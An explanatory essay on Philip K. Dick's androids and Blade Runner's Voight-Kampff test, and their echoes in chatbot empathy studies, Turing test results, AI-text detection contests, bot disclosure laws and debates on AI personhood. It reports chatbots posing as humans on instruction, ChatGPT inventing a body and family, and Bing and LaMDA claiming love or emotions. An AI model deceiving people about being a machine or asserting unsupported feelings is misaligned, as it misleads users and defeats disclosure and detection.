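# Philip K. Dick's influence on debates about AI safety and AI ethics

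## What did Philip K. Dick write about androids, and what did Blade Runner change?

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) was an American writer of dozens of books and hundreds of short stories. The Los Angeles Times (1992) called him one of the architects of modern science fiction. His 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* follows a bounty hunter who tracks down manufactured people, and Ridley Scott adapted it into the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. Writers on AI safety and AI ethics draw on both works when they discuss machines that pass for human and humans who lack feeling, but the book and the film differ on several of the points these writers use.

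### The novel and its animals

The novel takes place in and around San Francisco after a nuclear war, World War Terminus, has covered the Earth in radioactive dust. The authorities want the survivors to leave for Mars and the other colonies, and every emigrant receives a free android as an incentive. Dick's androids are living organisms that a company designs and grows, and nobody can tell them from people by sight. According to *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology*, by the literary scholar Christopher Sims, manufacturers first built them as soldiers, then adapted them as labour for the colonies, and now advertise them as companions. Sims thinks the colonists wanted them to be so human because they were lonely. Eldon Rosen, who heads the largest manufacturer, tells the police only that his firm made what the colonists asked for.

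Sometimes an android kills its owner and flees to Earth, where androids are illegal. Rick Deckard, who works for the San Francisco police, earns a bounty for each fugitive he "retires", the official euphemism for killing. When the story opens, an android has just put the department's senior bounty hunter in hospital, and Deckard takes over his list of six androids, all of a new and highly intelligent model, the Nexus-6.

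Few animals have survived the dust. Caring for one is a duty in Mercerism, the religion that practically everyone follows. Believers grip the handles of an empathy box and share the pain of Wilbur Mercer, an old man who climbs a hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him. They also feel the presence of everyone else who is using a box at that moment. Androids cannot take part. A live animal on the roof is therefore evidence that its owner has empathy, which androids lack. Because animals are expensive, it is also evidence of wealth. Galvan (1997), in *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, argues that people in the novel have turned live animals into fetishes, which display wealth and standing more than devotion to Mercer.

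Deckard once had a real sheep. It died of tetanus after scratching itself on a wire in a bale of hay, and he bought an electric copy so that the neighbours would not find out. He gives the copy as much attention as he gave the original, but owning it is "gradually demoralizing", a phrase Galvan quotes from the novel. When he finally shows his neighbour the control panel under the fleece, the neighbour, whose own horse is pregnant, pities him. Deckard's embarrassment is partly social and partly guilt, because the sheep died through his negligence and the copy hides that. He also values animals for more than status. Late in the book he finds a toad in the wilderness, and his joy has nothing to do with its price, though the toad turns out to be electric too.

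Dick said the idea for the novel came from reading the diaries of Nazi prison guards, one of whom complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake. He called his androids "deplorable" because they had no empathy. He used the word "android" for any being, whether manufactured or human, that acts without care for others.

### How the empathy test works

The law requires a bounty hunter to establish that a suspect is an android before killing it. Deckard does this with the Voight-Kampff test, which measures reactions that the subject cannot control. (Dick spelled the name "Voigt-Kampff"; the film's scripts added the "h", according to the *Blade Runner Movie Home Page*.) An intelligence test would be useless, because a Nexus-6 is cleverer than many people. A simple questionnaire would be no better, because androids have learned what a decent person is supposed to say.

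Deckard places a wire-mesh disk on the subject's cheek and shines a narrow beam of white light into the left eye to track the reactions of the facial capillaries and eye muscles. He then describes social situations, most of which involve harm to an animal, and asks how the subject would respond. In one, the subject receives a calfskin wallet as a birthday present. In others, a small boy shows the subject his butterfly collection, a rented cabin has a stag's head over the fireplace, or a cook drops a live lobster into boiling water. In some scenes the animal is a background detail that a subject can miss, such as the bearskin rug on which a nude woman is lying.

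When Deckard mentions the wallet to Rachael Rosen, who has introduced herself as Eldon Rosen's niece, she replies that she would refuse it and report the giver to the police. Her society would consider that a perfect answer, but spoken answers don't count in the test, so Deckard ignores it and watches his instruments. A human reacts at once, while an android, as Sims explains, needs a fraction of a second to imitate the reaction. The equipment resembles a lie detector, but Deckard is looking for the absence of a reaction rather than its presence. He reaches his verdict by weighing the whole series of responses, looking for ones that are late, too weak or missing.

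The police have only one other reliable check, a laboratory analysis of bone marrow. A court ruling against self-incrimination bars them from forcing anyone to undergo it, so they mostly perform it on dead bodies.

Dick's account of the test is not entirely consistent. Deckard tells Rachael that the questions do not produce the bodily responses the test measures when the subject is an android, but shortly afterwards her body does respond, only late. He calls the response simulated, although it is hard to see how anyone could fake a capillary reaction. If the reaction is genuine, the test measured how quickly she reacted, not whether she felt anything.

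### Where the test goes wrong

The police fear that the Nexus-6 can pass the test, so Deckard's superior, Inspector Bryant, sends him to the Rosen Association in Seattle to try it on a mixed group of androids and humans. Eldon Rosen offers Rachael as the first subject, and Deckard concludes that she is an android. The Rosens reply that she is human, but grew up on a spaceship and never absorbed the Earth's feelings about animals. They tell Deckard that he has just condemned a person on the basis of the test, and they threaten to make its failure public. Deckard believes them for a while. Then he remarks that his briefcase is made of genuine human babyhide, and Rachael reacts with horror a fraction of a second too late. Eldon Rosen admits that she is an android with implanted memories who did not know what she was.

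The instruments correctly identify Rachael as an android both times, but she almost passes because her makers have a good explanation for the result. Questions that rely on local taboos cannot distinguish an android from a human who has never learned them. Deckard in effect concedes this when he switches to a question about the killing of a baby, which he expects to horrify a human from anywhere.

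Bryant worries more about the opposite mistake. He tells Deckard that a group of psychiatrists in Leningrad believe certain schizoid and schizophrenic patients would fail the test because of a "flattening of affect", a clinical term for blunted emotional response. An officer who tested such a patient would kill a human being, and only a laboratory examination of the body would reveal the error. Deckard considers the danger purely hypothetical because people that ill are in institutions. Sims stresses that patients would bear the risk, since one who failed the test would die, while a fugitive android could only gain from being mistaken for a patient. Sims also cites the scholar Anthony Wolk's finding that Dick derived the test almost completely from J. S. Kasanin's psychiatric writings on schizophrenia. If that is right, the androids resemble the patients because Dick modelled the androids'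 defect on a human illness.

Deckard never tests a patient of this kind in the story, but he does test Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, who kills so readily that Deckard suspects him of being an android. Resch proves to be human, so the test can certify a man as human even though he feels nothing for his victims. Deckard then tests himself and discovers that he feels empathy for some of the androids he is supposed to kill.

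Galvan's reading shows two more problems with the test. She cites the critic Judith Kerman, who observed that indifference to the scenes Deckard describes would not "differentiate [androids] from modern Americans", most of whom see nothing shocking in a boiled lobster or a mounted stag's head. The questions work only among people who have lost nearly all their animals. Galvan also examines Deckard's interview with Luba Luft, a fugitive who has become an opera singer in San Francisco. Luft asks what a wasp is, confuses the printmakers Currier and Ives with a curry dish, and quibbles over the details of an imaginary film until Deckard has no usable response to measure. She offers to take the test properly if he takes it first.

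Even within the book, it is uncertain whether the androids lack empathy. Deckard insists that no android cares what happens to another. Galvan, drawing on the critic N. Katherine Hayles, points to Rachael, who has been a close friend of one of the fugitives for almost two years and seduces Deckard to stop him from killing them. When he kills them anyway, she pushes his newly bought goat off the roof. Her motive may have been jealousy or revenge, and an android without feelings would have neither. But Pris, another fugitive, finds a rare living spider and snips off its legs to see whether it can manage with four. John Isidore, the brain-damaged man who has befriended the androids, looks on in misery, and they suppose he is upset about what the spider was worth. These scenes suggest that the androids care for one another but not about the spider, and that they barely notice Isidore.

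### What the film changed

Scott's film, from a screenplay by Hampton Fancher and David Peoples, moves the hunt to Los Angeles in 2019 and drops much of the novel's setting. Filmsite's list of missing elements includes Mercerism, the empathy box, the radioactive dust and the mood organ, a machine on which Deckard and his wife dial the emotions they want to have. In the film he is divorced. Artificial animals remain, among them a snake whose scale gives Deckard a clue, but he doesn't own the electric sheep that he is ashamed of in the novel. Fancher took the film's title from a film treatment that William S. Burroughs had written from a novel by Alan E. Nourse, and it became the name of Deckard's job.

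Scott also wanted to avoid the word "android" because he thought audiences would already have a fixed idea of what one was. While rewriting the script, Peoples consulted his daughter, whose field was microbiology and biochemistry. She suggested "replicating", the process by which a cell copies itself, and either Peoples or Scott turned this into "replicant". The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *replicant n. 1* comes from the Fancher and Peoples script of 22 December 1980. Dick did not coin the word; his novel uses "android" and the slang form "andy". The film's press kit, reproduced on the *Blade Runner Movie Home Page*, describes a replicant as a genetically engineered creature made entirely of organic material, with no rights or protection under the law. That description also fits Dick's androids, so the new name changed the audience's associations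 more than the kind of creature being described.

The film changed details of the test. The press kit describes a machine with bellows that measures contractions of the iris and invisible particles given off by the body. Deckard usually needs twenty or thirty questions to identify a replicant, but he needs more than a hundred with Rachael, so she comes much closer to passing on screen than in the book. According to Off-world: The Blade Runner Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, she later asks Deckard whether he has ever taken the test himself, but he is asleep and does not answer. In Dick's novel, Deckard takes the test and is human. Scott has said in interviews that the film's Deckard is a replicant, while Harrison Ford, who played him, has said he did not think so.

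The film's most consequential change was to make the artificial people easier to pity. In both versions they live for about four years. In the novel this is because their makers have not solved the problem of replacing worn-out cells. In the film the manufacturer imposes the limit to keep replicants from developing emotions of their own, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Blade Runner* entry connects their anger against humanity with their short lives. Their leader, Roy Batty, comes to Earth to demand more life from the man who designed him. In the novel the character, spelled Roy Baty, holds a lighted match to the mutilated spider to make it walk. In the film he catches Deckard as he is about to fall from a roof, hauls him to safety, and dies lamenting that his memories will die with him. Rachael, who kills the goat in the book, saves Deckard's life in the film by shooting another replicant. Someone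 who knows only the film will probably think of the artificial people as wronged slaves and of the test as part of the wrong. Readers of the novel can reach the same view, but they have to do so despite the androids' cruelty to the spider.

Dick seems not to have minded the changes. He had attacked an early draft by Fancher for reducing his story to "a lurid collision between human and android", but the version that Peoples had revised by February 1981 delighted him, and he called it a reinforcement of his original work. He praised the last meeting of Batty and Deckard and the replicants' premature ageing, which he described as a new twist, although his own androids wear out just as fast. He was still looking forward to the premiere when John Boonstra interviewed him early in 1982. He had a stroke in late February and died on 2 March, less than four months before the film opened. In May,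 Del Rey reissued the novel with the film's poster on the cover and, according to the fan bibliography entry *Blade Runner*, under the film's title.

Later writers on AI draw on both the book and the film. The empathy test appears in both, but the phrase "electric sheep" is Dick's, while the term "replicant" was introduced by the film. The warning that human beings can turn into androids is also Dick's, and he developed it in speeches during the 1970s.

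## Can an empathy test tell a machine from a person?

### Chatbots take the test

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks people were asking it the empathy test questions from *Blade Runner*. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *Does This Android Dream of Electric Sheep?*, D'Arcy Norman (2023) published its replies to nine prompts, nearly all from the film, and concluded that it had clearly failed the test.

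ChatGPT identified itself as an AI in eight of the nine replies, usually adding that it therefore had no child, no mother or no arm for a wasp to crawl on. In the other reply, it said it would thank the giver of a calfskin wallet, which is the wrong answer in Dick's novel but one most people today would also give.

In the film's best-known question, the subject has turned a tortoise on its back in the desert sun, and the examiner asks why the subject isn't helping. ChatGPT replied that it could not walk, warned that overturned tortoises overheat, and mentioned the laws that protect them. It then recommended leaving the animal alone to "continue on its way", which an overturned tortoise cannot do. This looks more like an error in tracking the scene than a lack of empathy, though an examiner might mistake one for the other. Norman also found three other people's attempts from the preceding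 weeks, and the replies they received differed widely from his and from one another.

Two years later, *Do LLMs dream of electric sheep?* (2025), an article in the University of Waterloo's student newspaper, Imprint, presented three answers to each of eight questions and invited readers to pick out the human one. The article's writer had supplied one answer and ChatGPT the other two, one of them while playing a Waterloo student. The earlier disclaimers were gone, and ChatGPT now wrote as though it had a body and a family. It said that the wasp raised its heart rate, that a banquet of boiled dog made it gag, that its mother texted too much, and that not helping the tortoise "would feel inhuman".

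The human answers were often less kind. The writer would keep the wallet despite having once been vegan, and answered "I'd divorce" to the question about a husband hanging a nude photograph in the bedroom. The writer thought ChatGPT's answers were too tidy and advised readers to look for contradiction, odd humour and half-formed opinions. The advice may be good, but the article doesn't test it, because the writer already knew which answers were which and didn't report how readers guessed.

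### Why caring words are not enough

Deckard would have ignored these answers and watched his instruments. Without the instruments, the Voight-Kampff test is just a questionnaire, and a language model can answer as a caring person would, whether or not it cares, because it has learned the right replies from a large amount of human writing.

A chatbot also has no body to measure, as Imprint pointed out. The short delay that gives Rachael away has no equivalent either, because a chatbot's response time depends on its hardware and the length of its reply. The lack of a blush shows only that the chatbot has no face. The test was never able to show whether a machine could feel anything, which is a separate question.

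When judged on their words alone, chatbots can seem more compassionate than people, the reverse of what Dick's police expected. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a University of Cambridge study, compared replies from ChatGPT, Anthropic's chatbot Claude and British healthcare workers in nine situations, such as telling a patient about a serious illness. Thirty people rated each reply for compassion from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written it. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 and the healthcare workers 2.6, and the chatbots scored higher in all nine situations.

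A human wrote the lowest-rated reply, which told a patient that a blood sample had clotted and the lab needed another, with the apology "Sorry about that." Claude wrote the highest-rated reply, which apologised to a patient for a long wait in the emergency department, offered a blanket, water and snacks, and promised to return with news. The prompt had asked Claude to imagine being a member of the team, although it could not physically bring the items.

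The study is small, and its chatbot replies date from January 2024. Longer replies tended to score higher, and length accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in average ratings. The healthcare workers filled in an online form for modest pay. They spent between eight and fifteen minutes on all nine situations, with no patient present, so their replies are weak evidence of how they treat patients.

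For each situation, the raters also guessed which of two replies an AI had written, and in three of the nine cases most of them guessed wrong. But most guessed correctly in the cases where the chatbots' lead in compassion was largest. Raters could recognise a reply as a machine's and still find it more compassionate than the human one, so a high compassion score did not indicate a human author.

The study's design borrows from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, a figure that Imprint also quotes. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 had been instructed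 to play a particular kind of person, and without that instruction it passed for human in only 36 per cent of conversations.

A judge with an hour instead of five minutes, or with specialist knowledge, might do better. But the Voight-Kampff test is also a short interview with a stranger, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model. An examiner who sees only the text of the answers can't expect the test's questions to expose a chatbot whose operator has told it to pass as human.

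### The Voight-Kampff contest

Software does better than human judges at a related task, deciding whether a person or an AI model wrote a given text. Two research groups, PAN and ELOQUENT, have run a yearly contest in this task since 2024 under the name "Voight-Kampff". *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), which describes the plan for the third year, credits the name to the 1982 film in a footnote and uses the film's spelling. PAN specializes in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, and the contest has no questions about animals and no measure of empathy.

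AI-text detection does share one idea with Deckard's method, since many detectors ignore what a text is about and measure how predictable each word is, how often words recur, or how much sentences vary in length. Another such measure is how much a text can be compressed. Condrey (2026) explains in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that AI text tends to compress into a smaller file than human text because it is more predictable. These patterns are typical of present-day language models and don't show whether an author cares for anyone.

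In the first year, each detector received two texts, one by a human and one by a machine, and had to pick the human one. This proved easier than the organisers had expected. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second year, when detectors received one text at a time. The human texts included nineteenth-century novels, news articles, and essays by volunteers, some of whom had tried to hide their own style. Fourteen language models wrote the machine texts from summaries of human texts. ELOQUENT's participants contributed more machine texts that they hoped would pass as human.

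PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* sets out the rules for a contest in which detectors score each text from 0 for human to 1 for machine. A score of exactly 0.5 means that the detector cannot decide, and entrants should use it rather than risk a wrong answer. The final mark is the average of five measures. One is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. The others reward correct verdicts and well-judged confidence, and one of them gives an especially heavy penalty for labelling human text as machine-written.

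Twenty-four teams entered in 2025. The best detector, a language model that its developer had retrained to detect machine text, averaged 0.99. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of human texts and missed fewer than 2 per cent of machine texts. The organisers' strongest baseline, a simple program that counts words and short phrases, reached 0.92, and by their count only eight teams beat it. Most detectors still correctly labelled the texts by volunteers who had disguised their style. However, the detectors were wrong more than half the time on the hardest set of machine texts from ELOQUENT.

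Errors on human texts matter most to anyone who might be accused of passing off machine writing as their own. ELOQUENT chose 22 human texts, among them the Book of Esther, a Victorian treatise on bathing and two scam letters. On average the detectors flagged about 15 per cent of them as machine-written. Bevendorff and colleagues trace the errors to two texts that most of the detectors flagged, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and an introduction to large language models. These were the main source of errors, but they can't explain the whole figure, because two texts out of 22 make only 9 per cent even if every detector flags both. Some of the remaining errors must have come from bad detectors, since one flagged every human text and another flagged nearly three-quarters of them.

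In this contest, the treaty is like the patient Inspector Bryant worries about, a human who fails the test because the expected sign is missing. Diplomats write treaties in set formulas, so a program that looks for individual style will find little of it there.

A second task in 2025 dropped the assumption that an author must be either human or machine. Detectors had to sort texts into six kinds:

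- written entirely by a human
- written by a human and polished by a machine
- written by a machine, then altered by a machine to seem human
- begun by a human and continued by a machine
- mixed throughout
- written by a machine and edited by a human

The best of 21 entries had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.48 for the best baseline. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of relevant texts it finds.) This is much weaker than 0.99, and it concerns the way many people now write. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy an essay belongs in the second group, and labelling the essay either "human" or "machine" would misdescribe it. Dick's police don't face this problem, because everyone they test is either an android or a human. The organisers did not repeat the task in 2026.

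The main contest did return, and *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reproduces the final ranking. The winner averaged 0.975 and Thorat's entry 0.974. The organisers also ran the 2025 winner on the new texts, where it scored 0.968, level with the third-placed team, so the best systems had improved very little in a year.

These averages are less impressive than they look, because a dummy entry with no knowledge of the texts scored 0.728. The useful range therefore runs from roughly 0.73 to 1. The dummy's individual marks match what a program would get by calling every text machine-written when about three-quarters of them are.

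Good results on one collection of texts did not always carry over to the next. Condrey, whose company entered a detector built to work across genres, reports that it scored 0.979 on the 2025 texts but only 0.891 on the 2026 texts, and it finished seventh. One of the detectors that Thorat trained dropped from 0.977 to 0.882, although it still ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly. Its scores had shifted, so the fixed dividing line at 0.5 was now in the wrong place. Another improved from 0.924 to 0.96, so the new texts were not simply harder.

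A detector that ranks texts well but sets its cutoff in the wrong place is little help to a teacher or editor judging a single essay. They cannot tell from the score alone whether the essay resembles the texts used to tune the detector. Bevendorff and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits and say this is why many AI companies now put invisible watermarks in their models' output. For 2026 they added a contest in watermarking, which shifts part of the work from the person checking a text to the company that makes the model.

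### Disclosure instead of detection

A law can require whoever runs a machine to tell people what it is, so that they don't have to work it out themselves. The legal scholar Tim Wu proposed this in "Please Prove You're Not a Robot", an opinion article in *The New York Times* in July 2017. He was concerned about automated accounts that posed as voters, customers and members of the public, and called for a "Blade Runner law" against deploying any program that hides its identity to pass as a human. The media scholar Taylor Owen raised the idea in testimony to Canadian legislators the following year.

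Wu's law takes from the film the worry about machines that pass for people. Its name is slightly odd, though, because blade runners hunt replicants down, whereas the law would allow machines as long as they carried a label.

California enacted a narrow bot disclosure law in 2018. Senate Bill 1001, in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote through deception. An operator who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law does not cover a bot that only chats, jokes or makes friends, however human it seems.

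The state filled part of that gap with Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not, even if the operator did not intend to deceive anyone. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Repetition makes sense given the Cambridge ratings, since people who recognised a machine's reply could still find it the most compassionate.

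The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not apply where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Turing test results like Jones and Bergen's make the first exception harder to invoke for a chatbot whose operator has told it to imitate a person.

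In the United States the main objection is that such laws restrict free speech. People write bots and speak through them, in satire, art and political protest as well as fraud, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make speakers say things about themselves. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who developed this argument in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), were especially concerned about enforcement. If the authorities suspect that an anonymous account is a bot, its owner may have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise, so a false accusation could force a human critic of the government to reveal their identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on similar grounds to an early draft of SB 1001, which covered bots far more broadly than the final law and would have made platforms investigate users' reports of them.

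Supporters can reply that a narrow law avoids most of these problems. The final SB 1001 dropped the duty on platforms and applies only to deliberate deception about a sale or a vote. American courts have long let states punish commercial fraud and require plain factual statements in advertising, and "this is a bot" is such a statement. The reply is convincing for sales but weaker for elections, because courts protect political speech most strongly and anonymous pamphlets have a long history in politics.

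Narrowing the law does not remove the enforcement problem either. A regulator can easily find a company that sells a chatbot under its own name and check whether the notice appears. But someone who secretly runs a thousand fake voters will not label them, so an investigator still has to work out which accounts are machines.

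## What do writers on AI mean by "replicant" and "electric sheep"?

Writers on AI use the title of Dick's novel as a template for headlines and the titles of research papers. They usually keep the word "androids" and the question mark, and change the verb or what the androids dream of. These articles and papers cover subjects from machine consciousness to cartoon captions, and few address the question Dick was asking.

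### The question in Dick's title

To dream of something can mean to see it in sleep or to want it, and the second meaning matters more in the novel. EBSCO's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep? by Philip K. Dick* says that Deckard and his wife Iran "dream of being able to afford a real animal". Dick's title suggests that an android might also long for something, perhaps an animal as artificial as itself.

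After reading the police file on Roy Baty, Deckard wonders whether androids dream and decides that they evidently do, because some kill their owners and flee to Earth to escape servitude. According to the LitCharts study guide *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the file also describes Baty's talk of the sacredness of android life and his failed experiments with drugs meant to give androids a shared experience like Mercerism. Dick's androids therefore want freedom, and at least one wants the communion that humans find in the empathy box. It is more doubtful that they could care for a sheep, given that Pris cuts legs off a spider.

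Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, also uses "dream" to mean "want", but the dreamers are humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay is about the old ambition to automate work and create artificial life, which Portella traces back to Aristotle and the myth of Galatea.

### Titles about experience

Other writers use "dream" to mean having any experience at all. In UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), the journalist John Sanford profiles Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. Sanford opens with the empathy test from *Blade Runner*. He reports a survey of about 580 AI researchers, of whom 25 per cent expected conscious AI by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. Schwitzgebel makes no such forecast, but he expects that within five to thirty years an AI system may well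 claim to be conscious, that millions of people will believe it and millions won't, and that nobody will be able to say who is right.

*Yes, Androids Do Dream of Electric Sheep* (Jukes, 2026), an article in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, compares dreams to "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as fact. Despite the "yes" in the title, the article's theme is that hallucinations show how far machines fall short of the human unconscious. The comparison is loose because a language model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by predicting likely words. A hallucination is therefore no better evidence of an inner life than a correct answer.

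The philosopher Kristina Šekrst worries that people will take a chatbot's claims to have feelings as evidence that it is sentient. Šekrst's *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) counts as a hallucination any output that goes beyond what a model's data supports, including opinions and feelings. By this definition, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was hallucinating when it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and so was Google's LaMDA when it claimed to have emotions, a claim that convinced one of the company's engineers that it was sentient.

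Šekrst also asked OpenAI's models who the last survivor of the Titanic was, while varying the "temperature", which controls how readily a model chooses less probable words. At low temperatures, GPT-3 correctly named Millvina Dean. At higher temperatures, it gave more imaginative answers and named the wrong women. A chatbot's apparent spontaneity can therefore come from a setting that also makes it less accurate.

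But if the definition counts every claim to have feelings as a hallucination unless the data supports it, it might also count a conscious machine's honest report as one. Šekrst accepts that we might never be able to tell such a report from a hallucination.

### Titles about jokes and false statements

Computer scientists have adapted Dick's title for problems unrelated to consciousness. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) tested AI models on *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. The models had to pick the right caption from five, choose the better of two captions, and explain why a winning caption was funny.

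In an updated version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched captions to cartoons with 84.5 per cent accuracy, working from descriptions written by people. Three human testers, who saw the cartoons themselves, reached 94 per cent. GPT-4 was also worse than the testers at predicting which captions the public would prefer. A version of the older GPT-3, retrained on the contest, predicted the preferences of the magazine's editors with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with the testers' 65. Judges preferred a human author's explanation of a joke to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of cases. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. Even a perfect score would not show that a model found anything funny, since a person can explain a joke without being amused by it.

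CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, studied hallucinations in a narrower sense, as statements that the text given to a model doesn't support. Their example is a sentence about Deckard buying his wife Iran a Nubian goat. A summary saying he "can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the source, in which Iran is his wife. The true statement that the Nubian is a British breed would also count as a hallucination in a summary, because the source doesn't mention it.

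The researchers had an open model, Llama 2, summarise news articles, hold conversations based on a given fact, and describe restaurants from lists of their features. Human annotators marked the unsupported words. The researchers then trained "probes", small programs that read the model's internal numerical states as it writes, to predict which words the annotators had marked. On two of the three tasks the best probe had an F1 score above 0.9 for spotting responses that contained a hallucination, and it outperformed an expert human annotator.

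Like Deckard, the researchers ignored the subject's answers and looked for an involuntary sign. Their probes, like his test, were less reliable on unfamiliar cases. A probe trained on one task did poorly on another, and probes trained on errors that people had planted did poorly on the model's own. "Know" in the paper's title means only that a probe can recover the information from the model's states, not that the model is aware of its mistake. Researchers have built many such probes since. *PARALLAX* (2026) lists seven from 2024 and 2025, and reports that rival methods, which examine a model's output and require extra runs, did little better than guessing on one standard test.

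### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

The moral problem behind Sanford's profile is how to treat a machine that may or may not be conscious. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) describes an AI as having "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, and also reasonable to think it deserves far less. The phrase describes our knowledge of the machine, so better evidence could remove the doubt even if the machine stayed the same.

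Schwitzgebel assumes that an artificial person is possible in principle. He also assumes that consciousness is crucial, so that an AI without it falls far short of being a person, while an AI with the full human range of conscious experience is one. Theorists disagree widely about consciousness. Some attribute it to fundamental particles, and others doubt that dogs have it. Schwitzgebel thinks engineers will build sophisticated machines long before anyone settles the dispute, and that a robot could then be as conscious as a human according to one respectable theory and no more conscious than a toaster according to another.

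If people treat such a machine as property and it is a person, they are keeping a slave, and deleting it kills a person. Schwitzgebel supposes that the machine has a 15 per cent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription would then be like exposing a human being to a 15 per cent risk of death for the same subscription. He compares this to rolling a die when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1.

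Giving the machine full rights is dangerous too. Switching it off would then be murder, and testing it for safety in a simulated world might violate its privacy. In a later essay, *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel adds that rescuers would have to save two such machines before one human, even if both machines probably weren't conscious. He considers giving each machine 15 per cent of a human's moral weight, so that a rescuer would save seven machines before one human, but one human before six machines. This would still oppress the machines if they are persons, and still sacrifice people for them if they aren't. Giving them full rights in some areas and none in others might work better, but he would prefer that nobody create such machines unless it is truly necessary.

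The argument depends heavily on the probability. At 15 per cent the Disney example is disturbing, but at one in a billion few people would give up the subscription. Schwitzgebel admits that nobody could justify such figures with any precision. The comparison with death is also less clear for software that someone can restore from a copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, agree that copying would probably affect what we owe to an AI, but see no general reason to value its life less.

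These arguments depend very little on Dick's fiction. The 2023 paper cites his novel in a footnote, alongside the *Blade Runner* films and *Battlestar Galactica*, as a comparison for prejudice against other kinds of beings. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Garza gave a paragraph to Dick's "andys" and the film's replicants, as manufactured beings with almost normal human brains, and then remarked that "none of this matters". In their view, moral status depends on a being's psychology and social relationships, however it came into existence, and none of their premises relies on Dick.

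Even if it worked perfectly, the Voight-Kampff test would not resolve the dilemma either, because it measures empathy rather than experience. A being could suffer terribly without caring about anyone else. Most people would agree that such a human still has moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and a lack of empathy is no better reason to deny that status to an android.

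### "Replicant" as a label and as an appeal

Some writers use "replicant" for a convincing imitation of a person. Jukes calls language models the closest thing we have to the replicants in Blade Runner in terms of "interaction or communication". He contrasts them with today's killer robots, which are mostly small drones in Ukraine and don't look human. He also mentions predictions that the models will cut a "Blade Runner-like swathe" through white-collar jobs, a phrase that likens them to the man who hunts replicants in the film.

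Ross (2024), in *Can the prescience of Blade Runner engender a deeper understanding*, contrasts the film's biological replicants with today's most powerful AI, which has no body. Ross asked the roboticist Josh Bongard whether xenobots, tiny computer-designed organisms that his team builds from frog cells, are precursors of replicants. Bongard said he believed so, but stressed that researchers are building tools rather than colleagues. A replicant is made of living tissue and can hold a conversation, whereas chatbots and xenobots each have only one of these traits.

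The physicist Claude Canizares told Ross that most programmes in AI ethics deal with how AI treats humans, whereas *Blade Runner* is about how humans treat AI. Writers who want moral consideration for AI use "replicant" to discuss how humans treat AI. The Posthumanist's newsletter essay *We Already Covered This* argues that audiences of *Blade Runner*, *Westworld* and *Star Trek* decided long ago that it is wrong to treat artificial minds as disposable, but forget this when they open ChatGPT. The essay calls the androids in Dick's novel replicants and credits them with the story's deepest empathy, a description that fits the film's Roy Batty much better than the novel's Pris.

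The larger weakness is the move from film characters to chatbots. A film can make clear that a character is suffering, but no one has established that ChatGPT suffers. The Posthumanist replies that *Westworld*'s viewers are horrified whether or not its robots are conscious. But Schwitzgebel warns that people respond to eyes, cuteness and emotional speech, which may have little connection with consciousness, so they could pity the wrong machines and neglect others that deserve pity. He and Garza recommend designing AI systems to provoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' real moral status.

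### Precrime

The film introduced "replicant", but Dick coined "precrime" in his 1956 story "The Minority Report". In the story, three people who can see the future let the police arrest others before they commit murder. The head of the system, John Anderton, admits that the people he locks up have broken no law.

Critics of predictive policing now apply the word to software that estimates who will offend, or where. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed such a project at Britain's Ministry of Justice, which was studying whether official records could identify people likely to commit murder. The ministry had called it the "homicide prediction project" and said it was only for research.

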